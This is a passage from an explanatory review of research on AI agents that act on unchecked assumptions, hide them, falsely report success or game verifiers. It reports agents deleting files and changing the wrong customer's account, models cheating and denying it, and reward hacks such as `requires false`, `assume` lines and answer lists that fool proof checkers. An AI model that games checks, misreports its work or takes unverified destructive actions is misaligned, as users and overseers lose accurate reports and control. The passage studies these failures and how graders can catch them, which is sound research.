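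To see whether this causes harm in a more realistic setting, Zhao and colleagues modified tau-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle requests from shop customers. Its search tool returns the first customer with a given name and zip code. The researchers added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the one making the request. When the search returned the wrong customer, 13 earlier agents changed that person's account in about a quarter of conversations, usually without questioning whose it was. Two of the newest models did so in about one in five. The original benchmark could not have exposed the assumption that the search returns the right customer, because no two of its customers share a name and zip code.

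### Guessing when a request is ambiguous

In *Just Do It!?*, published a year earlier, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested agents on ambiguous requests that involved a whole computer desktop. In one task, the user says that a script in the current folder tidies up files and asks the agent to run it. The folder contains two scripts. Agents often picked one by its name without reading it, and the script deleted all the files. In another example, an agent filling in a tax form assumed that the user was a citizen with a disability, because that lowered the tax.

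Shayegani and colleagues call the wider tendency "blind goal-directedness", in which an agent pursues a goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. Thirty of their 90 tasks concern assumptions under ambiguity. Across nine models, the agents intended to act on an unwarranted assumption in 74.0% of runs on these tasks and carried out the action in 42.6%. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate of intent, at 56.7%, and DeepSeek-R1 the highest, at 90.0%. Telling agents to consider the context or pause before acting reduced blind goal-directedness, but much of it remained.

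The researchers refined the tasks until they reliably provoked the behavior, so 74% does not estimate how often agents guess in ordinary use. The models are also from 2025, and the results from Zhao and colleagues suggest that newer ones have improved on tasks where something on the screen warns them. The folder with two scripts contains such a warning, since anyone who lists the files can see both.

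### Answers that the agent never checked

An agent can also rely on an unchecked fact when it only has to answer a question. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested web-browsing agents on 220 requests using real English and Korean websites. For each request, people listed what an agent would have to see to justify an answer, such as a product's price and dimensions. A judging model then compared the agent's answer with the screenshots from its visit.

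The strongest agent, based on Google's Gemini, appeared to succeed on 83.2% of the tasks. That figure breaks down as follows:

| Gemini agent's result | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|
| Saw the required evidence, and the evidence supported the answer | 48.6% |
| Saw the required evidence, but the answer went beyond it | 21.8% |
| Never saw the required evidence | 12.7% |

In one run, a user asked what the health website WebMD says about burnout. The agent replied that WebMD recognizes it as a real medical condition, but it had only reached a page of loosely related search results, and that statement was nowhere on the screen. Another agent stayed on the front page of the course website Coursera and recommended a data analytics program as suitable for beginners without opening the program's page. Both agents assumed that the website's content matched what the model remembered or expected.

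These figures count answers that lack evidence, which may still be true, so they don't show that a third of the agent's answers were wrong. A user who accepts such an answer is trusting the model's memory on matters such as prices and availability, which change. The judging model makes mistakes, though it agreed with human labels on 91% of a sample. Three people reviewed the 27 Gemini runs it had marked as missing the required evidence, and all three agreed with it on 25.

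Checking didn't always take more browsing. On the Korean sites, the Gemini agent's fully supported answers averaged 16 steps, compared with 19 for all its apparently successful answers. Easier tasks may explain some of the difference, but the result doesn't support the idea that agents skip checking because it takes too long.

### Asking too much and assuming too much

An agent that can settle a question by looking should look, because that costs the user nothing. The harder choice comes when only the user knows the answer. A simple rule weighs the two costs. If an assumption is wrong with probability p, a wrong assumption costs L, and a question costs c, then the agent should ask when

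p × L > c.

In the topology study, unrestricted questioning took 59 questions to prevent six errors, or about ten per error. The restricted version asked six questions and left three errors, and preventing those took 53 more questions, about 18 each. Eighteen interruptions are too many if a wrong specification only means another solver run, which usually takes a few minutes, but they are worthwhile if a workshop would otherwise make a part that breaks. These figures are rough because they come from one run on each brief, and p is unknown to the agent in advance. The agent's own marks were a poor guide because they also covered most of the correct specifications.

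Zhao and colleagues require the agent to look or ask, however unlikely a second match is, rather than make this calculation. That seems right for an irreversible change to a record that may belong to somebody else, because the agent would otherwise be weighing the user's time against a stranger's loss. For a draft that the user will review anyway, the rule would produce many needless questions, and disclosing the assumption is usually enough.

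An agent also has to ask a question whose answer settles the matter. Asking for a name again doesn't help when two customers share it. In the modified shop benchmark, the two newest models sometimes told the customer that the account might be wrong. They still made 14 changes to wrong accounts, ten of them after an answer that fit both customers.

Zhao and colleagues got the best result with a search tool that, when two customers matched, returned neither and requested a street address. When customers knew their address and gave it truthfully, the agents never touched the wrong account and completed 66.5% of the tasks, compared with 66.0% when only one customer matched.

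## Whether agents report what they assumed

When an agent can't check a fact and has nobody to ask, it can still tell the user that it assumed the fact. A user who reads "this plan works if the office door is unlocked" knows to check the door before sending the robot. Most of the evidence is about how often agents admit visible failures, which is easier than reporting an assumption. One large proof project provides more direct evidence.

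### A vacuous theorem in a design document

Xv6 is a small operating system that students use in laboratory courses. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, describe how Claude Code agents proved it correct in Rocq under their direction. The kernel, the core that manages memory, files and devices, has 6,657 lines of code. The proof has about 1.6 million lines and took 102 days. The final theorem covers what a user sees on the screen. If the user types `echo hello world`, the system may print only `hello world` or one of a few permitted errors. Files that the user saves must also survive a reboot.

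Towards the end, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to confirm that every project was complete and to archive the finished project documents. They expected it to say yes, but it replied that one project, crash safety, was incomplete because its theorem was vacuous. The theorem assumed that the machine started every reboot with a fresh copy of the original disk instead of the disk's contents at the moment of the crash.

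A crash safety theorem should guarantee that the disk is still usable after the power fails while the kernel is halfway through writing a file. The agents assumed that the disk is never half-written when the power returns, so even a kernel that scrambled the disk at every power cut could satisfy the theorem.

The agents did mention the assumption in the design document, but only as one bullet point in a long list of low-level details, and neither researcher had read the whole list. An assumption placed where readers are unlikely to see it, whether in such a list or on line 4,000 of a source file, does not count as disclosed.

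Rocq couldn't have flagged the reboot assumption either. Each theorem about a kernel function takes as premises that the functions it calls are correct, and a separate "link" file automatically discharges those premises with proved theorems. If two agents rely on conflicting specifications, the final theorem fails to compile. But the reboot assumption was part of the crash safety theorem itself, so no link file had to discharge it.

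The agents did not record other assumptions in any document. As they worked, they decided what the goal was, which constraints applied and what the code was meant to do. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found it infeasible to review all of these assumptions, especially when one agent directed many others. A bad assumption could leave the agents stuck for no apparent reason.

An agent also can't report what it hasn't noticed. One agent, unable to verify a function that allocates space for new files, changed the kernel's code and added an axiom. The axiom hid a real bug that the agent had not spotted, so it could have told the researchers about the axiom but not about the bug. The project automatically lists the axioms its main theorem depends on, which makes this shortcut easier to find than the one about reboots.

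### Starting again with a fresh agent

Kaashoek and Zeldovich's remedy is to replace an agent when it finishes or gets stuck. They first have it write the state of the work into a status document. A new agent, which has seen none of the earlier conversation, reads that document and the project's notes. It then explains to them what is done, what the problems are and what it plans to do next.

The new agent works only from written documents. If its predecessor assumed something without recording it, the new agent starts without that assumption and may get past the obstacle. An assumption that was recorded has a good chance of appearing in the explanation, which is much shorter than the documents.

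The remedy works less well on assumptions already built into the code. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that agents revising existing specifications tended to return to the original design unless someone supervised them closely. The two researchers don't count how often a fresh agent exposed a hidden assumption, so the evidence is their experience on one project.

The question about the archive may be just as useful. An agent asked for a summary can choose what to mention, but it couldn't archive a project without deciding whether the work was finished.

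Asking an agent doesn't always produce an honest answer, though. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying an intent to deceive, but warns that such behavior could mislead users when success is hard to verify. The xv6 agent had an easier question to answer, since it only had to report what a document contained rather than admit to cheating.

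### Reporting a failure that is in plain view

In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested roughly the simplest form of disclosure. They wrote 100 tasks in which a tool or check that the model needs has already failed. For example, the file the user wants summarized is missing, the program that runs the tests has crashed, a web page won't load, the model lacks permission, or the data is out of date.

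The model doesn't operate any tools. It receives the user's request and a fixed record of the failure, then writes a reply. Its score depends only on how honest and useful that reply is, so it can't do better by choosing a different tool or trying again. The graders also have a list, hidden from the model, of the evidence that a genuine success would require and the help that is still possible.

The graders look for two errors:

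- False success is an unsupported claim that an unavailable action, check or task succeeded, such as "the tests pass" after the test program crashed.
- Fabricated detail is specific content, such as a number or a quotation, that depends on evidence the model never received.

A model could avoid both errors by refusing every request, but that wouldn't help someone who only needs to attach the file again. So Zhu and colleagues also record whether the reply discloses the problem, suggests a workable next step, gives useful help or refuses more than necessary.

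Six models answered each task twice under each of three sets of instructions. The baseline asked for an accurate and helpful reply. The second version also told the model not to claim anything it hadn't seen or done, and to disclose the limitation. The third, called an evidence contract, required four labelled fields. If an agent filled them in for the theorem `returned`, which covers only even numbers, the report might read:

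```
STATUS: Partly done. Proved for even n only.
EVIDENCE: The file compiles with the hypothesis (h : Even n).
LIMITATION: The proof does not cover odd n.
NEXT ACTION: Prove the odd case and remove h.
```

The table shows how often each model falsely claimed success.

| Model | Baseline | Told to be transparent | Evidence contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Micro | 15.5% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
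| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Ministral 8B 3.0 | 29.5% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5% | 20.5% | 2.0% |
| All six | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |

Fabricated details followed the same pattern, falling from 28.3% of replies to 14.3% and then 0.8%. The share of useful replies rose from 74.9% to 89.2% and then 98.8%, so admitting the failure didn't make the models less helpful. The more capable models didn't have the better baseline either, as Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, had the lowest rate.

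Most of the false claims came from tasks in which the user applied pressure. The tasks were divided equally among five types. One type had neutral wording, and in the others the user expected a certain answer, was in a hurry, demanded a choice between fixed options or asked the model to conceal the failure. Zhu and colleagues break down the results for Claude, GPT and Nemotron, the three models they tested first. Under the baseline instructions, these models falsely claimed success in 85.0% of replies to the forced choices and almost never when the wording was neutral, urgent or expectant. Their average over all tasks was 28.5%, so the requests for concealment must account for nearly all the other false claims, at a rate of up to 57%.

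These models rarely invented a success when the user allowed "I couldn't check" as an answer. The comparison is rough because each kind of pressure was tested on different tasks. The experiment also can't show which part of the evidence contract helped. Because every tool in it had failed, it can't show whether the contract makes models reluctant to report a real success either. Zhu and colleagues report no check of how well independent graders agreed.

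An added assumption is probably harder for an agent to disclose than these failures, which were explicit, recent and the main topic of the conversation. The agent may have made the assumption hundreds of steps earlier without triggering an error message.

### Admissions that drift during training

Whether a model admits failure can also depend on accidents in its training. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied this in reinforcement learning, which makes a behavior more likely when it leads to a reward. Their main task was Countdown, in which the model must combine four given numbers with arithmetic, using each exactly once, to reach a target. A second task was to find the shortest path through a small grid. A program can check answers to both tasks exactly, so nobody has to judge whether the model failed.

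Feng and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, on 1,000 Countdown examples, 135 of which ended with an honest report that the search had failed. They then trained it with 300 steps of reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers but did not reward admitting a wrong one. They ran this second stage 20 times with different random seeds.

A script searched the model's reasoning for admissions, using a list of phrases such as "unable to find", "closest" and "give up" that Feng and colleagues fixed before the runs began. The disclosure rate is the share of finished but wrong answers that contain such a phrase. A human reader checked a sample of 97 responses, agreed with the script on 80 and never rejected an admission it had found, so the script is more likely to undercount admissions than to overcount them.

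On average, training made little difference. The model admitted 67.7% of its failures beforehand and 62.8% afterwards. But the individual runs scattered widely, with ten ending above the starting rate and ten below it. Other models and the second task showed the same scatter:

| Model and task | Runs | Failures admitted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 26–90% | 34–49% |
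| OLMo-2-1B, Countdown | 20 | 7–90% | 38–49% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, shortest path | 20 | 0–99% | 46–61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 19 | 0–77% | 15–56% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Countdown | 8 | 6–63% | 30–62% |

The 32B model had no training examples of failure reports. Instead, a prompt told it to report failures. The script missed many of the model's admissions. After calibration against a blind reading of the responses, the range was 17–100%.

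The 1.5B runs solved fairly similar numbers of problems, but one model reported a quarter of its failures and another reported nine-tenths. A developer who compared them only by problems solved would miss this difference.

Very small differences in training were enough to change how often models disclosed their assumptions. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues kept the seed and the data the same and changed only how the computer grouped its calculations. The groupings are mathematically equivalent but produce different rounding errors. Across six groupings, disclosure ranged from 18.6% to 84.8%. In another experiment, they saved a model halfway through training and continued from that point ten times with different random choices. They ran eight such tests, and in the one with the widest spread, final disclosure ranged from 11% to 88%.

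Their explanation is that the reward barely constrains this behavior. They tested this with the sentence "Thanks for the question." When the training examples gave no rule for using it, its frequency after reinforcement learning ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether the sentence should appear, all 20 runs followed the rule perfectly at step 150, and 19 still did at step 300.

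A model that doesn't admit failure can stay silent or claim success. In one false claim, the model worked out that 18 − 5 − 3 = 10, wrote "Yes!", and then submitted 18 − 5 − 3 + 5, which is 15. In the 7B runs, an average of 27% of failures ended in a false claim of success and 21% in silence.

Feng and colleagues reduced both false claims and silence by penalizing the model for drifting from its starting behavior on wrong but properly formatted answers. In the 7B runs, false claims fell to 14% and silence to 2%, and results varied much less between runs. In the 1.5B runs, the penalty also made disclosure more consistent, but average disclosure stayed about the same and the model solved a smaller share of problems. Because the penalty preserves existing behavior, it offers little to a model that never reported failures before training.

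The instability isn't universal, since Microsoft's Phi-4 admitted failures at a uniformly high rate in a small test. Countdown also makes failure easy to notice, because the model can check its arithmetic. Feng and colleagues can't tell whether a model that didn't report an error missed it or noticed it and left it out. The same doubt applies to an agent that doesn't report an assumption.

### A ledger of assumptions

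An agent can report an assumption more reliably if it recorded the assumption when making it. *Solver Agent* (Morgensztern, Fierro Cota and Mininno, 2026) presents a system for mathematics and theoretical physics that requires this. One language model, the main solver, directs the work and hands computations to other models. Everything goes into a permanent ledger.

Before deriving anything, the main solver must record how it reads the problem, including definitions, conventions and the cases where it expects the result to hold. If the problem has several reasonable readings, the solver records its choice as an assumption entry. It cites these entries in the later steps that rely on them.

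Suppose a user asks how long a one-metre pendulum takes to swing out and back. A three-line ledger might look like this:

```
e1  assumption    The swing is small, so sin θ ≈ θ.
e2  derivation    The period is 2π√(L/g).               uses e1
e3  final answer  The pendulum takes about 2.0 seconds. uses e2
```

A reader who follows the citations back from e3 reaches e1 in two steps and learns that the answer may not hold for a wide swing. For example, the period is about 2.4 seconds if the pendulum starts horizontal. The citations also show what needs redoing if the user rejects e1. The old entries stay in the ledger with a changed status, and the corrections come after them.

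Separate models check the work. One verifier receives only a single step and the entries it cites. If e2 didn't cite e1, this verifier would have no grounds for replacing sin θ with θ and ought to reject the step. However, the main solver decides which steps are important enough for this check. A second verifier reads the whole ledger, working from the answer back to the problem. Its instructions include looking for assumptions that the solver overlooked or strengthened without an entry. The user receives the answer only after this verifier approves it.

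Morgensztern and colleagues acknowledge that the design is limited because "an assumption can only be scrutinized once it has been written down". The solver got 2.0 seconds for the pendulum by using the strength of gravity on Earth, but no entry in the ledger lists this assumption. On the Moon, the same pendulum would take about 4.9 seconds. A verifier might notice the missing assumption, but it is a language model with much the same habits as the solver, so it may miss it too.

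A Lean proof can't use a hypothesis that isn't in the file, whereas a ledger entry can rely on a fact it doesn't cite. But Lean can't handle the informal arguments and numerical evidence that physicists often work with. Morgensztern and colleagues had the impression from their own sessions that their system was less likely than ordinary chat interfaces to declare results it didn't have. They have published the sessions so that others can read the ledgers.

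### What developers and outside testers measure

Developers publish some figures on honest reporting in system cards, the documents that describe a new model and how it was tested. In a review of the card that Anthropic released with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Digital Applied (2026) cites a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries for Fable 5, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6.

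This measure is directly relevant to disclosure because a user would expect the summary at the end of a coding job to mention any assumptions. A fourteenfold drop is a large improvement, but an honest summary can still leave out a condition that the model never noticed, so the rate of undisclosed assumptions could be higher than 4.6%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions that testers found the newest models communicate more clearly than their predecessors, but a clear summary can omit a condition just as easily.

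In an update to the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures in such tests "does not establish reliability across settings". The card also covers cases in which the model reasons about how someone will grade it. A model that does this might disclose more in a test than in ordinary work.

Gray Swan, an outside security company, has compared 20 models from several developers, including Google, on a broader measure. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. InternetUA's *Агенти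 OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, lists several of the rates.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

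In one run, Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. It acted as if nobody needed the file but hadn't checked, and it finished without filing a report.

However, these rates combine runs like this one with runs in which the agent tampers with its own score, so they don't isolate added assumptions. Like the ImpossibleBench rates, they would probably also miss the patch that makes `average([])` return 0.

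## Training rewards that encourage or penalize added assumptions

Ilin explained hypothesis creep as a rational strategy for an agent that optimizes for compilation. Researchers can test such an explanation by training copies of one model on different rewards and comparing what the copies learn.

In reinforcement learning from a verifier, a model attempts each task several times, often eight, and a proof checker, test suite or other program scores every attempt. Training then makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose seven attempts at a hard proof fail honestly and score 0, while the eighth adds a hypothesis that the grader doesn't catch and scores 1. The average is 1/8, so training makes the eighth attempt more likely and the seven honest ones less likely. If all eight score the same, the model learns nothing from that task.

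### When hiding an assumption pays

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, illustrates the incentive. Suppose a model can't solve a task completely. It can hand in an honest partial answer, which earns h, or it can add an assumption and present the work as finished. A finished solution earns 1. The grader catches the hidden assumption with probability d, and the model then loses c. On average, hiding the assumption earns

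(1 − d) − dc,

so it pays whenever this is greater than h. With d = 0.3 and h = 0.2, hiding earns 0.7 − 0.3c, which stays above 0.2 until c exceeds about 1.67. The penalty for getting caught therefore has to be larger than the reward for a perfect solution.

| Chance of catching it (d) | Credit for an honest partial answer (h) | Hiding pays while the penalty c is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.67 |
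| 0.1 | 0.2 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |

Raising c alone also discourages hiding assumptions. At d = 0.3, the average reward for hiding them falls from 0.4 when c is 1 to 0.1 when c is 2. But a large penalty also lowers the average reward for good work, because the grader flags some of it by mistake. If c is 7 and the grader wrongly flags 5% of complete solutions, a complete solution earns 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.6 on average.

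Many training setups count both a partial answer and a detected cheat as failures, so h = 0 and c = 0. Hiding an added assumption then earns more on average than disclosing it whenever d is below 1. A model can learn to hide assumptions without reasoning about these values, because training reinforces whichever behavior earns more over thousands of attempts. When two behaviors earn the same reward, chance can determine which one the model learns, as happened with the admissions of failure in the Countdown runs.

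### A condition that no input can meet

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. A programmer writes preconditions after the word `requires` and postconditions after `ensures`, and the verifier tries to prove that the code meets them. This method is supposed to return the absolute value of x:

```
method Abs(x: int) returns (y: int)
  requires false
  ensures y >= 0 && (y == x || y == -x)
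{
  y := 7;
}
```

`Abs` always returns 7, yet it verifies because its precondition is `false`. No input satisfies that precondition, so there is no case to prove. Another method in a verified program could never call `Abs`, because the caller would first have to prove `false`. A grader that checks `Abs` by itself won't run into this problem because it doesn't check any callers.

An `assume` statement moves the condition out of the specification and into the code:

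```
method Abs(x: int) returns (y: int)
  ensures y >= 0 && (y == x || y == -x)
{
  y := 7;
  assume y == x || y == -x;
}
```

Dafny takes the assumed line as true and derives the postcondition from it. This version is more dangerous to callers because its specification looks complete. A caller can "prove" that `Abs(3)` is 3 or −3, but the program will return 7.

A 2023 Dafny post describes two optional warnings, one for contradictory assumptions, which make a proof vacuous, and one for assumptions that no proof needed. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (2025) uses unsatisfiable cores to detect both. To prove a claim, the verifier's solver shows that the assumptions and the opposite of the claim can't all be true together. An unsatisfiable core is a set of those statements that conflict on their own. If the core doesn't include the opposite of the claim, the assumptions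 contradict one another.

The warnings would catch `requires false`, but they wouldn't catch this:

```
method Abs(x: int) returns (y: int)
  requires x >= 0
  ensures y >= 0 && (y == x || y == -x)
{
  y := x;
}
```

Some inputs meet this precondition, and the proof needs it, so neither warning applies. Most of the harmful assumptions in the earlier cases have this form.

### Paying for specifications that rule something out

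The temptation to write `requires false` is greatest when the model writes the specification itself. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, trained models on that task. Each model received a working Dafny program without its specification and had to supply one that verified. The reward came in stages:

| Stage | Reward |
|---|---|
| The answer contains usable Dafny code | 0.05 |
| The code compiles | 0.15 |
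| The program verifies | 0.30 |
| The specification rejects known wrong outputs | up to 0.50 |

Under these rules alone, `requires false` would earn 0.50 because it passes the first three stages, while a serious specification that compiles but doesn't verify would earn 0.20. Huang and colleagues therefore give zero reward to empty specifications such as `requires false` and `ensures true`, and to any answer that contains an `assume` statement or alters the original program.

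The last stage goes further. For each program, the researchers ran the code on several inputs and replaced the real outputs with wrong ones. A good specification should reject the resulting pairs. One of their examples is a program that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty:

| Input | Real output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 14 |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 100 |
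| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 3 |
| empty list | −1 | 99 |

If the model writes a precondition that the list is not empty and a postcondition that the result is at least as large as every element, its specification rejects 3 but accepts 14 and 100. It also accepts 99 for the empty list, because a specification doesn't restrict outputs for inputs that its precondition excludes. With one rejection out of four, the model earns 0.50 + 0.125 = 0.625. If it drops the precondition and also requires the result to come from the list when the list is not empty, it rejects three pairs and earns 0.875. So an unnecessary precondition lowers the model's reward whenever a test uses an excluded input.

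A graded reward can also keep improving a model whose specifications already pass a yes-or-no comparison. In an earlier design, a model got full marks once its specification was provably at least as strong as a reference. One reference, for a program that searches a list for a name, required only that a "yes" answer be correct, so a program that always answered "no" would satisfy it. The model trained with the older reward added a condition about the first item in the list and got full marks, although its specification rejected only five of the eight wrong outputs. The model trained with the graded reward wrote a condition covering every position, and its specification rejected all eight.

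The researchers tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 232 longer programs that they had kept out of training. Its specifications rejected 24.3% of wrong outputs, up from 18.2%, but still let through about three-quarters of them. The share of programs for which at least one of eight attempts passed verification rose from 11.2% to 16.8%.

Huang and colleagues report no run without the rules that give zero reward for `assume`, altered code and empty specifications, so their experiment doesn't show how much those rules helped. If the rules look only for particular text, a model could write `requires a.Length < 0`, which no array satisfies, and still receive a reward of 0.50. The researchers did test removing other rewards in a smaller model. The rejection rate for wrong outputs fell from 22.2% to 19.1% when they removed the reward for rejecting them. It rose to 29.4% when they instead removed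 the reward for verification, but fewer programs verified than before reinforcement learning.

### Weak specifications and leaked answers

In the reverse task, the model gets the specification and writes the program. Max Tan studied this in an MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). The training set had 618 programming problems translated into Dafny, each with an English description and a formal specification. A program earned a reward of 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. The grader compared the `requires` and `ensures` clauses with the originals and gave 0 for any change. It also rejected `assume false` and an annotation that turns verification off.

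Training seemed to work very well. On 265 held-out test problems, the average reward of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 0.022 to 0.581. To find out where the gains came from, Tan read the answers to the five test problems that the training software had logged. The programs that verified were often very short. The specification for one problem, about packing cowbells, required only that the result not be negative.

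The model's entire program was `result := 0;`, which is correct if any non-negative number is acceptable. The English description doesn't support that assumption, but the model didn't have to add it, because whoever translated the problem had already left out the real requirement. The comparison of clauses found no problem because the model hadn't changed any of them.

In another problem, the model had to find the area left on a farm. The specification defined a helper function, `RemainingFarmArea`, as a·b − a − b + 1, and required the result to equal that function's value. The model called the function. Its program adds no assumptions, and the answer would satisfy a user, but rewarding it harms the training because the model earned full reward without working anything out.

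Five problems are too few to estimate how much of the 0.581 came from such shortcuts. Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger collection of 2,334 Dafny tasks for faithfulness to the English, leaked answers and difficulty, and kept 1,149 of them. On these tasks, the average reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. Part of the drop from 0.581 must come from the difficulty filter, which also removed easy problems that didn't allow such shortcuts.

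Harder tasks also teach less. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of eight contains both successes and failures with probability

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

When the model solves a task with probability p = 0.5, a group of attempts has a 99% chance of including both successes and failures. At p = 0.02 the chance is about 15%, so under a pass-or-fail reward, most groups fail entirely and leave the model unchanged. Removing exploitable tasks makes the reward a more accurate measure of real solutions, but the model also earns it less often.

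In a later run, a 30-billion-parameter model got up to four attempts, with the verifier's error messages in between, and solved 31.1% of the filtered test tasks. Altering the specification or bypassing the verifier carried a penalty of 0.5. With h = 0.1 for a program that only compiles, the earlier calculation implies that the original reward made such cheating worthwhile unless the grader caught it at least 90% of the time. The penalty lowers that threshold to 60%. The run also changed the model, the number of attempts and the rest of the reward, so its results don't show how much the penalty contributed.

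### Rules that cover only the examples

The clearest evidence that a reward can cause this kind of behavior comes from Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. Their tasks describe several trains and their cars, and label each train as eastbound or westbound. The model has to find a general rule that explains the labels. If train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is:

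```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).
```

This reads: a train T is eastbound if it has a car C and the color of C is red. A model can also answer with a list:

```
eastbound(train0).
```

A grader that checks only the labels accepts both. The list is correct assuming no trains will ever exist beyond those in the task. The task doesn't grant that assumption, and the list is useless to someone who wants a rule for new trains. The patch in the code repair section that looked up answers in a list of the 16 tested queries relied on the same assumption about queries.

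Helff and colleagues tell the two apart by renaming the trains and cars and keeping everything else the same. Train0 becomes t1, but its red car stays red. The rule about red cars still gives the right labels, but the list fails because it refers to a train that no longer exists. An answer that passes with the original names and fails with the new ones counts as a shortcut. The test needs only the model's final answer, so it also works on commercial models whose reasoning is hidden.

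The benchmark has 1,000 tasks in four levels of difficulty, and these results are for the hardest 250. The last column is the sum of the other two, which is what a grader that checked only the labels would have reported.

| Model | Found a real rule | Used a shortcut | Apparent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |
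| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0% | 1% |

The label-only grader would have ranked the weakest GPT-5 model first. GPT-5 mini also took more shortcuts when it had more time to reason, with none at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high across all 1,000 tasks.

Some shortcuts were harder to spot. GPT-5 once wrote what looked like a rule, but its condition listed many individual cars by name. Helff and colleagues read this as a sign that training may reward concealment as well as shortcuts. The model could also have been trying to satisfy the required format, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

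The models that the researchers believe were trained without reinforcement learning from verifiers took no shortcuts. This suggests that such training encourages shortcuts, but the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and the models being compared differ in many other ways. Reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to shortcuts, since OLMo-3 went through it and took none. OLMo-3.1, which had the same setup but a longer period of reinforcement learning, took 13.

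A controlled experiment removes most of these doubts. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps each, changing only the grader. One copy was rewarded for correct labels on the original names, and the other for correct labels after renaming. The first copy did equally well on both measures for about 250 steps. After that, its score on the original names kept rising while its score after renaming levelled off, until the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the second copy, the gap stayed near zero.

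A grader that accepts answers tied to the examples can teach a model to give such answers, at least for one small model and one kind of puzzle. The renaming test catches only assumptions about names. Suppose every eastbound train in the examples is short and has a red car. The rule "eastbound if it is short and has a red car" passes the renaming test, even though the train's length may be irrelevant.

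### Padding an explanation with extra reasons

In the other controlled experiment, Arunkumar and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter models to explain why an access policy allows or blocks a request, such as an intern's attempt to email personal data to a public website. Each request has ten features, including the user's role, the destination and any earlier violations. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to try every one, determine which features matter to a decision, and so calculate the true reward exactly.

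A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values settles the decision, whatever the other features are. It is minimal if no feature can be dropped. The exact reward combines two quantities. Precision P is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient set, and recall R is the share of the best-matching minimal set that the explanation covers. Apart from small deductions for excessive length or the wrong decision, the reward is

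2PR / (P + R).

The researchers compared this with cheaper rewards that people might use when the exact one isn't available. One of these checked only whether the cited features were sufficient. The models started at a true quality of 0.731:

| What the reward checked | True quality after training |
|---|---|
| The exact measure | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| The same measure, with a language model reading off the cited features | 0.865 |
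| Only whether the explanation gave the right decision | 0.714 |
| Only recall | 0.692 |
| Only whether the cited features were sufficient | 0.667 and 0.639 |

In the first of the two runs in the last row, the training reward reached 0.940 while the true quality fell to 0.667. The model had learned to cite more features. In one late example, it cited eight features when only three mattered. The eight were sufficient, so the training reward was 1.00. The exact measure gave a score of about 0.55, with precision of 3/8 and recall of 1.

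Citing extra features to explain a decision is like adding premises to a proof, which never makes a valid proof invalid. If three features settle a decision, those three plus five others settle it too, so a reward for sufficiency can never fall when the model cites one more feature. The longer explanation is also a weaker general statement, because "any request with these three features is blocked" covers many more requests than the version with eight.

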